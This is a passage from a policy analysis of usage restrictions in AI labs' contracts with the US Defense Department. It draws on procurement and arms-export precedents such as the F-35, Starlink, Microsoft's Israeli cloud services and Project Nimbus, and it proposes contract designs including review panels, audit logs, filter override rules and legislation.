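Favourable conditions also helped the programme succeed. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan, 1993), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists four reasons for the success, beginning with low technical risk. Both companies were improving existing engines, so the Air Force did not have to pay for an invention to have a choice between them.

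It did not repeat the success with its next fighters. Ferreiro, in *From the Chairman and Executive Editor*, his introduction to an issue of the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal*, notes that the better engines and savings did not recur with the fifth generation, which includes the F-35. The Pentagon cancelled the F-35's alternative engine in 2011 after years of argument about the expense. GAO reports that Pratt & Whitney was late delivering all 123 engines due in 2024. A second supplier might have had the same trouble with parts and factories, but the Department would have had another company to order from.

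### What carries over to AI contracts

In the F-35 and TransDigm cases, the gap in the contract helped the supplier because the supplier held the repair instructions or cost figures needed to fill it. With usage restrictions, the Department usually has this advantage, because it controls both the records of use and the policies that the clauses refer to. A dispute over what "high-stakes" covers should therefore favour the Department. Labs should do better on matters where they hold the knowledge, such as why a model fails, how to fix it, and what the next version will cost.

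The comparison is weakened most by how long the products last. The Department will depend on Lockheed's data for as long as it flies the F-35, possibly another 60 years, while labs replace their models within months. Suppose a supplier can extract 10 a year from a customer that would have to pay 40 to leave. If the product lasts two years, the customer stays, since staying loses it only 20. If the product lasts 20 years, staying would lose it 200, so it should pay the 40 and leave. The F-35 is a bad case because leaving costs far more than any plausible overcharge. With AI models, the Department can reconsider at each new generation, so a lab has less time to exploit a contractual gap in its favour.

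Palantir's Maven platform, the connections to classified databases and users' habits would all survive a change of model. So if AI produces a supplier with Lockheed's kind of leverage, it is more likely to be an integrator than a lab. A lab whose model is interchangeable also has little chance of holding the customer to promised usage restrictions.

Labs also depend less on the Pentagon than traditional defence contractors do. Carril and Duggan attributed restrained prices to the government being the main customer, and TransDigm earned about a third of its revenue from defence-related sales. A lab with large civilian revenue can give up military sales more easily than Lockheed could, which should make its restrictions firmer. The supply-chain label removed much of that advantage by threatening civilian business. No study of ordinary procurement covers a customer that threatens a supplier's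 other sales, so the older evidence probably understates the Department's power over labs.

The engine competition applies better to AI labs. The Air Force had to create General Electric's engine with public money, whereas civilian customers have already paid for several good language models. The Department can therefore restore its leverage quickly and cheaply, as it did after February 2026. But the Air Force used its leverage to get a more reliable engine, and both companies gained a reason to improve. When the Department uses its leverage to remove usage restrictions, competition among the labs does not help the people those restrictions protected.

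None of this research measures how often a government exceeded a limit on use, because contract databases record prices, dates and modifications, and few contracts contained such limits. Researchers could still use the modification records to test part of the argument. If the findings on overloaded officials apply, the AI agreements that the Department rushed to rewrite in 2026 will need more changes in their first few years than its other software contracts. If the F-35 pattern applies, those changes will favour whichever side could more easily do without the other. A series of amendments tightening usage restrictions while the Department had several willing suppliers would be hard to reconcile with either the F-35 case or the spare parts case.

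## When suppliers limited how a state used their technology

The best evidence on how well limits on use hold up comes from a few cases that became public. In some, an American technology company restricted how a foreign government used its technology, or gave up the right to do so. In others, a government sold weapons with conditions on their use. The useful facts about each case are what the restriction was, how vague it was, who could see a breach, who could stop the use, and what happened next.

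### Starlink near Crimea

In September 2022, Ukraine sent drone boats full of explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. They lost their connection before reaching the ships and washed ashore.

Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, first wrote that Musk had secretly told his engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that SpaceX had never activated coverage there and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to extend it. CNN and the Washington Post then corrected their reports (Snopes, 2023). Isaacson admitted his mistake in a post reproduced by Fortune (2023), saying that, according to Musk, the policy was in place before the attack. According to Computing's *Musk 'switched off Starlink in Ukraine over nuclear fears'*,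 Isaacson added that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed they had coverage all the way to Crimea.

According to the correction, SpaceX declined a new request to extend its service, whereas Under Secretary Michael feared that Anthropic might cut off a service in the middle of an operation. The drones would have failed either way, but Ukraine lost nothing that SpaceX had already agreed to provide.

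Musk said that Starlink's terms of service ruled out offensive military action because Starlink was a civilian system. "Offensive" is a vague word, since Ukraine was launching a surprise raid on anchored ships, but a lawyer could call it self-defence because the ships belonged to the navy of a country that had invaded Ukraine. Nobody had to settle whether the raid was offensive, because SpaceX decided where its satellites provided service. A geographic limit needs no interpretation, but it is rigid and would also have cut off a rescue boat.

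SpaceX could tell the purpose from the request itself, without monitoring anyone's messages. Musk wrote that the "obvious intent" was to sink most of the Russian fleet, and that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", as quoted by Fortune (2023). DW's *Ukraine* (2023) also describes the episode as a refused request.

The Pentagon reportedly responded by buying control over the service. In June 2023 it confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine, but it did not publish the terms. The Week's *Elon Musk used Starlink, which saved Ukraine, to thwart a Ukrainian attack* notes that the New York Times had reported Musk's refusal that July. The Times also reported that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had approved a deal for 400 to 500 new terminals, and that the Pentagon would decide where in Ukraine they worked. If so, the Pentagon obtained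 the right to draw the boundary itself instead of bargaining over the meaning of "offensive". Property-rights theory suggests this solution for a buyer who fears that the supplier will switch off the service. Money may also have mattered, since Musk said SpaceX had spent tens of millions of dollars supporting Ukraine.

### Microsoft and the intercepted calls

Microsoft's dispute over an Israeli military customer comes closer to a test, because the company reached opposite conclusions about the same customer within five months. In May 2025, after employee protests, Microsoft (2025) reported that reviews by its own staff and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in the Israeli government cloud, which other companies supplied.

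On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance and Targeting* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, the report linked the unit's AI analysis of the calls to arrests, blackmail and lethal strikes. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Israel's defence ministry.

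Smith said that Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but the published terms are less specific. The acceptable use policy in Microsoft's *For Online Services* forbids using a service illegally or "to violate the rights of others", and its list of banned uses does not mention surveillance. A separate code of conduct for Microsoft's AI services bans unlawful surveillance and the ongoing surveillance of an individual without valid consent. But storing a recording is not an AI service, so Microsoft probably had to rely on the general wording about rights for the archive itself. The ministry could have argued that Israeli law permitted the interceptions and that the terms did not specify whose law or which rights counted.

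Microsoft did not have to win that argument before acting. Its terms let it suspend a service for a violation, and limit access to an AI service if it has "a reasonable basis to believe" that a customer has broken the rules. The code of conduct lets Microsoft remove access at its "sole discretion". A customer who disagrees has to sue after losing the service. Under OpenAI's contract, by contrast, the Department's lawyers usually interpret the words first and the company has to object. Microsoft can also revise the AI code during a contract, and customers must follow the latest version. The wording can therefore change with the supplier's views, just as the meaning of "any lawful use" can change with the government's.

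The code also contains a clause like OpenAI's on "high-stakes decisions". Customers may not let an AI application make decisions without "appropriate human oversight" if it may significantly affect someone's legal position, finances, job prospects or human rights, or cause physical or psychological harm. "Appropriate" is as vague here as in Google's agreement with the Pentagon. But the clause lists the effects that trigger it and applies whether or not another rule requires a person's approval, so it covers much more than OpenAI's.

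Detecting the breach was harder than acting on it. Microsoft's privacy commitments stopped it from opening the ministry's files, so the investigators used the company's own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages. They found evidence of the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. At the rate in the Guardian's headline, "a million calls an hour", an archive would grow by 12 terabytes a day if each recording took up half a megabyte. A supplier could see that growth on a bill, but not whether the data was phone calls or drone video. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

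Microsoft changed its mind between May and September after people outside the company supplied new evidence. Protests by employees may also have made it more willing to act on what it found. The wording of the policy does not explain the change. Two copies of the terms titled *For Online Services*, from February 2025 and June 2026, open their lists of banned uses with the same lines.

The cut-off ended Microsoft's part in the storage, but it probably did not end the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted, according to extracts from the Guardian's reporting collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Straight Arrow's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech* reports that an Israeli official told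 CNN that Microsoft's decision had not impaired the military's operations. The official had an obvious reason to say so, but the quick transfer makes the claim believable.

Microsoft lost some business as a result. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, a May 2026 report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes based partly on unnamed sources, describes defence units moving much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. The ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, probably on a smaller scale. The head of Microsoft Israel also left after an investigation into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about what the ministry was doing.

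That allegation matters for OpenAI, which presents its security-cleared staff as a safeguard. Microsoft promised in its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, to review how it manages employees' clearances in some foreign markets. Cleared staff may learn things they cannot lawfully tell their employer, so the people best placed to notice a breach may be unable to report it.

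The report also mentions an arrangement like the one Anthropic reportedly offered the Pentagon. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Microsoft gave Israel emergency help in rescuing hostages and reviewed requests one at a time, approving some and denying others. A supplier can evidently consider exceptions case by case during a war. But the help was limited and brief, and Microsoft has not published how many requests it denied or how long each decision took.

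### Project Nimbus and the right to suspend

Israel had already protected itself against this kind of cut-off in its main cloud contract. In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to supply the government with cloud and AI services for an initial seven years. In October 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported on the terms from leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. According to their report, the companies may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use violates their terms of service or their policies change. A company that restricted use would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. The Guardian adds that the rule protects military units and security services as well as civilian ministries.

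According to the ministry's analysis, Israel may use any service it likes, as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term is similar, and in both cases the customer is a state that makes the law limiting its use.

Google has described the deal differently. The Intercept (2024) quoted its statement that the Israeli ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". Both accounts could be true, since the ministries may have agreed to follow the policy in a contract that prevents Google from enforcing it. According to an Israeli government memo written months after the signing, the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their terms of service to the contract. Google would not say which demands it had accepted and insisted that nothing had changed, while the Finance Ministry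 refused to disclose the terms. The leaked text is good evidence, but neither side has confirmed it.

Nimbus also shows that parties can write very exact terms when the customer wants them. Israel worried that a foreign court might order a company to hand over Israeli data and forbid it to tell anyone. In that case, the contract reportedly requires the company to send Israel, within 24 hours, a payment whose amount encodes the foreign country's international dialling code. An order from the United States, whose code is 1, would mean 1,000 shekels, and one from Italy, whose code is 39, would mean 3,900. Google and Amazon deny evading their legal duties. Parties who can agree on that much detail could presumably define "serious harm", which the companies' policies prohibit but leave vague.

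According to the documents, the ban on suspension existed because officials feared that the companies might give in to employees, shareholders or activists and "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage". Suppose that protests over one military unit threaten to cost a company 30. Without the clause, the company drops the unit. If dropping it brings a penalty of 50, the company keeps serving the unit unless the protests threaten to cost more than 50. Google and Amazon still run the servers and could physically stop the service, so the clause works by making that more expensive than continuing.

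There is no public sign that Google or Amazon has restricted Israel's use of their services under Nimbus. They may know little about that use, since Amazon says it does not "have visibility into" its customers' workloads. Both companies reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept Israel's conditions. As in Carril and colleagues' study of defence purchases, the buyer's rules influenced which suppliers won. Suppliers willing to serve a state without limiting its use can then take on work that a stricter rival drops, as Amazon reportedly did.

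### Weapons sold for "legitimate self-defense"

Governments have long attached conditions to weapons exports. *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* (Grimmett, 2012), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the American rules. The Arms Export Control Act allows sales only for certain purposes, chiefly "internal security", "legitimate self-defense" and collective action under the United Nations Charter. Neither the Act nor the 1952 agreement under which Israel buys American equipment defines these terms. The president or Congress decides what they mean in each case, so the supplier's interpretation is the official one.

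The 1952 agreement limits the use of American equipment to purposes such as internal security and legitimate self-defence, and rules out "any act of aggression". The US government applied the same words to a series of Israeli operations, with very different results.

| Israeli operation | American finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hostage rescue at Entebbe, Uganda, 1976 | No violation | None |
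| Operations in Lebanon, 1978 and 1979 | Israel "may" have violated it, in both cases | None |
| Bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, June 1981 | Israel "may" have violated it | Delivery of 16 aircraft suspended until August 1981 |
| Invasion of Lebanon, 1982 | Israel "may" have violated it | New exports of cluster bombs stopped until November 1988 |
| Bombing of the PLO's headquarters in Tunis, 1985 | No violation | None |

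The word "may" has a legal purpose. If the president or Congress formally finds a "substantial violation", the country loses its eligibility for American arms, although the president can sometimes waive part of the penalty. Grimmett found that neither had done this since the law's main revision in 1976. Reporting that a violation "may have occurred" has no automatic consequence, so presidents could express disapproval and then decide what penalty to impose, if any. The law's most severe penalty was apparently too severe to use, which is similar to Tillipman's objection that terminating a whole contract is a poor way to enforce a limit on one use.

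Presidents relied instead on other powers in the same law, which let the government suspend a sale when the national interest requires it and revoke an export licence without notice. The 1982 suspension of cluster munitions was one example. The JTA news agency reported at the time that a State Department spokesman repeatedly called the suspension a "policy decision" and that it was unclear exactly which weapons it covered. Israel's use of cluster munitions came into question again after its 2006 war in Lebanon, but the State Department refused to treat a preliminary American report on it as a final judgment, according to DefenceTalk. In May 2024, when the Biden administration held back a weapons shipment to Israel, the Congressional Research Service (2024) described several ways a president can change or end a sale.

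The suspension of cluster bomb supplies lasted the longest, and the restrictions on their use may also have been the most exact. In the 1970s Israel had reportedly accepted secret terms that limited the bombs to defined military targets in wars against organised armies. If so, the case is some evidence that exact wording helps, since dropping cluster bombs on Beirut violated those terms much more clearly than it violated a limit to "legitimate self-defense". But cluster bombs also leave unexploded bomblets that journalists and doctors can find, and Congress was holding hearings, so the wording was only one of several differences that could explain the longer suspension.

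The United States also put a hold on new military sales to Indonesia after its invasion of East Timor in December 1975, but equipment already on order kept arriving and sales resumed the following July. Deliveries to Argentina stopped for about five months after it occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982. The embargo on Turkey, which had used American equipment in Cyprus in 1974, lasted longer, until 1978, because Congress imposed it against President Ford's wishes. In each case the supplier could stop further shipments but could not disable what it had already delivered. Similarly, a lab that hands over a model's weights can withhold updates but cannot disable the model.

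Britain relied on the buyer's assurances when it sold Indonesia Hawk jets and Scorpion light tanks. Ministers told Parliament that the Indonesian government had promised not to use British equipment offensively or to violate human rights. In 2003 the Indonesian army deployed Scorpions in its offensive against separatists in Aceh, and news coverage showed them there. Ministers raised concerns with Jakarta but said they had no evidence that the army had used the tanks to violate human rights. The deployment was harder to reconcile with the promise not to use British equipment offensively, but Britain did not declare a breach. It had little control over tanks it had already delivered, and a finding of breach would have made its later sales harder to defend.

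American law has since dealt with part of the detection problem. Every agreement to sell major military equipment since November 1999 must give the United States the right to verify credible reports of misuse. The government that objected to Anthropic's question about a military operation therefore requires its own customers to accept such questions. The two positions do not strictly conflict, because an elected government, unlike a company, answers to its voters for where its weapons go. But the 1999 rule shows that the United States regards a right to check on use as a normal term of supply that a foreign military can accept without handing over command of its operations.

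### Wording, detection and control compared

| Case | Restriction | Who could see a breach | Who could stop the use | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, 2022 | No "offensive" military use; in practice, an exact limit on coverage | SpaceX, because Ukraine's request revealed the purpose | SpaceX | SpaceX refused; the Pentagon later reportedly bought control over coverage |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Vague: no violating "the rights of others", plus a more detailed code for AI | Mostly outsiders; Microsoft had only business records | Microsoft | Microsoft disabled some services; the unit reportedly moved its data |
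| Project Nimbus, since 2021 | Vague policies, which the contract reportedly overrides | Largely the customer | The companies physically, but the contract reportedly forbids it | No known restriction |
| US arms to Israel, 1976–1988 | Vague: "legitimate self-defense"; reportedly stricter terms for cluster bombs | Everyone, since the attacks were public | The US, for future deliveries only | From no penalty to a six-year suspension of one weapon |
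| British arms to Indonesia, 2003 | Vague: no "offensive" use, no human rights violations | Everyone, since the deployment was public | Britain, for future deliveries only | Complaints, but no finding of breach |

The vagueness of the restrictions does not account for the different outcomes. Nearly all of them were vague, yet suppliers' responses ranged from immediate refusal to no action. Comparisons under identical wording are more persuasive. Microsoft found no breach in May but enough evidence to act in September, under the same terms and with the same customer. Under one agreement, the US government found no violation in two Israeli operations and a possible violation in four others, and it penalised only two of those four.

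Detecting the breach mattered in Microsoft's case, but detection was not enough in Indonesia's, where the tanks were easy to see. The clearest pattern is that suppliers stopped a use when they still controlled the service and had kept the right to withdraw it. Under Nimbus, Google and Amazon run the servers, as Microsoft does, but have reportedly given up the right to suspend service. This suggests that exact wording matters more in the clauses about monitoring and suspension than in the description of forbidden uses. If so, Google's reported promise not to "control or veto" the Pentagon's lawful decisions weakens its restrictions more than the word "appropriate" does.

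In each of these cases, the restricted customer was also a foreign government. Israel could move its data and shrink Microsoft's next contract, but it could not order American agencies and contractors to stop dealing with the company. When the US government became SpaceX's customer, SpaceX reportedly gave it control of the coverage. Google left Project Maven in 2018 without punishment, but it did so by declining to renew the contract rather than by restricting a use during it. When Anthropic tried to keep limits on the US government's use of its model, the government labeled it a supply-chain risk. A lab that hosts its model and has the right to suspend it may therefore still find it too risky to use that right against the US government.

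Five cases cannot prove any of this, particularly because the public knows of them only through leaks, protests or visible wars. Suppose that governments break 100 restrictions and suppliers stop 10 of the breaches. Because cut-offs make news, the public might learn of 8 of those 10, but only 5 of the 90 that continue. Suppliers would then appear to stop 8 of 13 breaches, or about 62%, when the true figure is 10%. This selection could also hide the benefits of exact wording, because when a clear ban deters an officer from trying something, there is no breach to report.

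Microsoft's renewal with the Israeli defence ministry could be a better test, since both sides now know that the company will use its right to suspend service. If control matters as much as these cases suggest, the ministry will either demand a ban on suspension like the one in Nimbus or keep only routine software with Microsoft. The control explanation would look weaker if the ministry returned sensitive work to Azure, let Microsoft keep its right to suspend it, and bargained only over a more exact definition of surveillance.

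## Contract designs that would change the prediction

A lab negotiating with the Pentagon may not get control of the service or the right to suspend it, but it could ask for narrower changes to a clause like OpenAI's on "high-stakes decisions". Each change below fixes one weakness, and most work only if combined with another.

### A list, and a procedure for everything else

OpenAI's clause covers only decisions for which some rule already requires a person's approval. A former CIA lawyer argues in In Re Arkansas' *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* that such borrowing from existing law restricts very little. Courts have decided few national security cases, so few uses are clearly illegal, and a customer limited to "lawful purposes" does not breach the contract by doing something only arguably illegal. A clause could name the decisions itself. One written for illustration might read:

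> The AI System shall not decide to (a) attack a person or place, (b) detain someone, (c) revoke a security clearance or benefit, or (d) investigate a named person in the United States. No official shall approve a decision to do any of these things without examining the underlying evidence. Any other use of the AI System that could deprive someone of life, liberty or livelihood needs the Panel's consent, which the Panel shall give or refuse within 72 hours. Later changes in law or policy do not loosen these limits.

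Under this clause, a model may still rank 200 targets, but an officer who approves the top five without opening the files is in breach. A score alone may not trigger an investigation. Software may block a hostile internet address without human approval, but it needs approval to disconnect a base hospital's network. Item (d) refers to anyone in the United States because OpenAI's phrase, "U.S. persons and nationals", leaves out undocumented immigrants and foreigners on temporary visas, as In Re Arkansas points out.

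The last sentence is a freezing clause, and OpenAI may already need one. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Just over three months earlier, OpenAI had signed a clause that depends on the Department's approval rules.

The words are easy to draft, but the Department would have to reveal its plans. The second sentence is meant to stop anyone from reading the list as allowing whatever it omits.

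No known AI agreement with the Pentagon contains a list like this. The March amendment to OpenAI's contract comes closest, but it gives only one example, purchased data. Some legislators favour lists. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office argues that militaries must set out which decisions stay with people however good the AI becomes. A single word can change how much such a definition covers. Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous only if it can select *and* engage targets, while S. 4697, a bill before the U.S. Congress, says "identify, select, or engage", which covers many more systems.

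### An interpreter other than the customer

A list does little if the Department alone decides what falls under it. To rule on disputes, the Department and the lab could each name one expert with a security clearance and choose a third together when they sign, before either knows what the first dispute will be about. British construction firms have had a similar system since 1998. Either side can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally rules within 28 days, and both must comply unless a court or arbitrator later decides otherwise.

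Whether the use can continue while the panel deliberates may matter more than who sits on the panel. The Department gains from delay if the use can continue, and the lab gains if it must stop. Even 72 hours is too long during a missile attack, so the clause would need an exception that lets a named commander go ahead and explain afterwards. The parties could cap the exception at, say, five uses a year, so that a commander who used it for routine work could have none left for an emergency.

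Under Secretary Michael would probably object that the panel had a role in the operational decision chain, as he did with Anthropic. The panel would rule on kinds of use, mostly in advance, which only partly answers the objection. The Department also controls clearances, so it could leave the panel short of members unless the contract named substitutes.

In Re Arkansas favors letting the lab review novel uses and withdraw its product from bad ones. The lab would then interpret the contract, but its right to withdraw may be worth little in a war. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

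Neither the Department nor any lab has announced an outside panel. The defence law for fiscal year 2026 does require the Department to develop internal processes for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI models, as Basumallik and colleagues describe. The Department's own officials would run them, so the customer would still interpret the limits on its own conduct.

### Logs that make a breach provable

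A panel also needs evidence, such as a log that would record what an officer asked, what the model returned, which files the officer opened, how long the review took and who signed. The panel could then apply the European court's test from the credit-scoring case and ask how often officers depart from the ranking.

Reviewers don't have to read every decision. If officers approve 10,000 decisions a year and 2% break the rule, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one breach. Sampling exposes a pattern of breaches, though it misses most individual ones.

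Because the Department could withhold the log as classified, the clause should let cleared auditors read it for the panel. It should also state that the panel will treat a disputed use as a breach if the Department cannot produce the log for it, so that withholding records hurts the Department's case.

Exact measures encourage token compliance. Axios reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, to keep the operator from becoming a rubber stamp. A log could show precisely whether operators followed the rule, but an operator could comply and still approve 200 targets in under 17 minutes, at five seconds each. The rate at which operators depart from the AI's recommendations is harder to fake, though an operator could swap one target at random to look independent.

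A full record of what American commanders ask an AI system would be valuable to foreign spies, and officers may use the system less if they expect audits. The Department is not known to have promised any lab access to such a record. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee proposal that weapons systems keep records of their target selection data and logic. The Department would presumably keep those records, so they would help inspectors and Congress more than labs.

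### Filters, with a rule for lawful requests

Unlike a panel or auditor reviewing a use after the fact, a filter acts before harm occurs. But OpenAI's published terms leave open whether its filters may block a lawful request.

Filters will often block permitted requests, because even a good filter makes many mistakes when breaches are rare. Suppose officers send 100,000 requests a month and 50 of them break the contract. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest stops 45 forbidden requests and about 500 permitted ones. About eleven in twelve blocks are errors, and the Department will see the lab as a supplier that keeps blocking permitted work.

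An agreed rule could sort blocks by cause. If the request is on the list, the block stands. If the filter made a plain mistake, the lab must fix it within a day. If the two sides disagree, a named officer may override the block, the override is logged, and the panel rules within 72 hours. The drawback for the lab is that some forbidden uses will go ahead for up to three days. But the lab could better answer the D.C. Circuit's worry about suppliers blocking authorised functions, since a block that follows the contract's procedure is hard to call manipulation.

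Neither OpenAI nor Google has published a rule of this kind. Tillipman reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". The Department has that reason to put up with the filters only while OpenAI's models are hard to replace.

### Guiding principles and a joint board

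Panels and logs help settle disputes, but a formal relational contract is meant to prevent them by changing what each side thinks it is owed. Frydlinger and Hart (2023) recommend this kind of contract in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*. It is an enforceable agreement built around six principles: loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity. Loyalty means treating the other side's interests as comparable in importance to one's own, and equity means seeking proportionate outcomes. The parties work out the principles face to face, set the price and duties to match them, and meet regularly to apply them to situations the contract doesn't cover.

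Their model builds on Hart and Moore's theory of shading. Suppose a new use of the AI model appears, and adding a human check would cost the Department 20 and be worth 30 to the lab. Without principles, the Department thinks it owes nothing and the lab feels entitled to the whole check. The Department does not add the check, which wastes a gain of 10. If the lab shades by half of its grievance of 30, the Department loses 15, which brings the total loss to 25.

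Suppose that principles lead the Department to provide 30% of the check and the lab to expect 80%. The wasted gain is 7. The lab's grievance is half of 30, or 15, so the Department loses 7.5 to shading, and the total loss falls to 14.5. In this model, the principles bring the two sides' ideas of a fair outcome closer together but do not make either side more forgiving.

The best evidence comes from Vancouver Island, where a health authority hired a group of doctors to care for hospital patients. Under a conventional contract, the authority refused repeated requests for more paid hours as workloads rose. Some doctors then declined to admit patients from the emergency room, and in 2015 the administration suspended some of their privileges. The two sides began work on a formal relational contract in 2016 and signed it in 2018. The contract had no term for a pandemic, but when Covid-19 emptied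 60% of the beds, the two sides agreed on a cut in hours that kept every doctor employed.

Frydlinger and Hart report similar improvements in three other deals. In one, the accounting firm PwC accepted a price rise above the 2% a year that a subcontractor's agreement allowed, because a national wage settlement had raised costs. A manager at the facilities company ISS thought PwC would have refused under the old contract.

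This evidence is thin because it covers four contracts and relies largely on interviews with people who had chosen the method. Frydlinger advises companies on such contracts, though not on these four. The parties also changed their meetings and often their pricing, so nobody can isolate the effect of the principles, as Frydlinger and Hart acknowledge. In the experiment by Gibbons and colleagues, prompting pairs to adopt principles barely changed their earnings, so I would expect less from the method than the interviews suggest.

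This kind of contract also takes time to negotiate. The hospital contract took about two years, while OpenAI and the Department negotiated for a few days, and Altman later admitted that the deal was "rushed". An opportunistic party could threaten to sue over a vague principle to extract a concession. Under the principles, the parties are supposed to consider each other's interests, but not those of a person the system flags.

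One advantage of written principles fits the Pentagon well. Officials who inherit a contract may doubt that an informal understanding binds them, and a written principle removes that excuse. The closest military precedent is the Australian navy's "relational charter" with certain suppliers, which is separate from the formal contract. Frydlinger and Hart cite a study that found significantly better results. The Pentagon's planned working group with AI labs would provide the regular meetings, but OpenAI's announcement did not mention shared principles or any power for the group to make decisions.

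### The same terms for every lab

All of these terms are hard to keep if a rival will sign without them. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Department "We'll do whatever you want."

Suppose four labs equally split classified work worth 60, so each earns 15 while all insist on the same restriction. A lab that drops the restriction alone takes all 60 and loses 10 in reputation, leaving 50. If all four drop it, each is left with 5, which is still better than the nothing a lone holdout would get. Every lab therefore drops the restriction and ends up with 5 instead of 15.

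If the labs agreed with each other to insist on usage restrictions, they might break antitrust law. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, and in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) the Supreme Court held that the boycott had broken antitrust law, even though the customer was a government and the lawyers said their clients would benefit. A pact about usage restrictions would not fix a price, so judges might weigh its effects instead of condemning it outright. Few labs would want to test this in court against a customer that had just blacklisted one of them.

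Competitors can lawfully coordinate in two ways, both of which go through the government. They may jointly petition for a rule that binds them all. The Defense Production Act also lets the executive sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Hegseth threatened to use the same Act against Anthropic. The Department and OpenAI both already want identical terms, but the Department chose "any lawful use" as the term.

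### A statute in place of a clause

Tillipman notes that contracts bind only the parties that sign them. A law would bind the Department whichever lab's model it used, or if it built its own. It would also strengthen existing contracts without renegotiation, because each new approval rule Congress passed would widen the scope of OpenAI's clause and narrow what "any lawful use" permits.

Congress usually sets military policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). On autonomous weapons, it has so far mostly required the Defense Department to report to it, though proposals made in 2026 go further. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Department must brief Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves, and, since the 2026 NDAA, give written notice within 30 days of any waiver.

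| Proposal | Main limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | No AI launch of nuclear weapons, no AI spying on Americans, no autonomous killing without human authorisation | Introduced in March |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Senior approval and notice to Congress for "high-consequence" uses; AI may not replace human judgment on force or detention | Introduced June 2 |
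| Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act (Coons and Reed) | Human oversight and manual override until systems prove reliable; no mass surveillance of people inside the United States | Introduced June 8; the main model for the Senate committee's text |
| Senate committee's NDAA for 2027 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", means of intervention, targeting records, no AI launch of nuclear weapons | Committee approved it 18–9 on June 10; no floor vote on the bill |
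| House NDAA for 2027 | The Department must update its own policy within a year and identify the commanders responsible for each use of force | Passed 216–212 on July 22 |

Gillibrand's bill comes closest to a rule on high-stakes decisions, but it lets semi-autonomous systems identify and prioritise targets, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. A model could therefore still rank the 200. According to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), the Coons–Reed surveillance ban covers "persons inside the United States", which includes people whom OpenAI's amendment omits. Liang found the committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

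The Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted the Coons–Reed language and much of Senator Mark Kelly's bill on what O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) call the AI-powered kill chain. The text keeps the vague phrase the Department favours but adds duties that an inspector could check. It doesn't address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still waive those duties. Critics quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) call the provision a step forward but say it may preserve only the appearance of human control unless Congress adds ways to hold people accountable.

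These provisions became tied to disputes over other issues. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill in July over the war in Iran (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), and the House tied its version to a disputed voting law. By September 18, when POGO (2026) reviewed both bills, Congress was preparing to reconcile them. On October 22, the Center for American Progress was still calling for the AI limits (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). The NDAA for 2027 does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. That is late but not unusual, since committee leaders released the previous year's final text on December 8 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2026 NDAA*).

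A law protects outsiders only if someone can enforce it on their behalf. The duties in these proposals are owed mainly to Congress, in the form of notices, records and reports. A person whom the Pentagon's system flags would need something like the German borrower's right to complain to an independent body.

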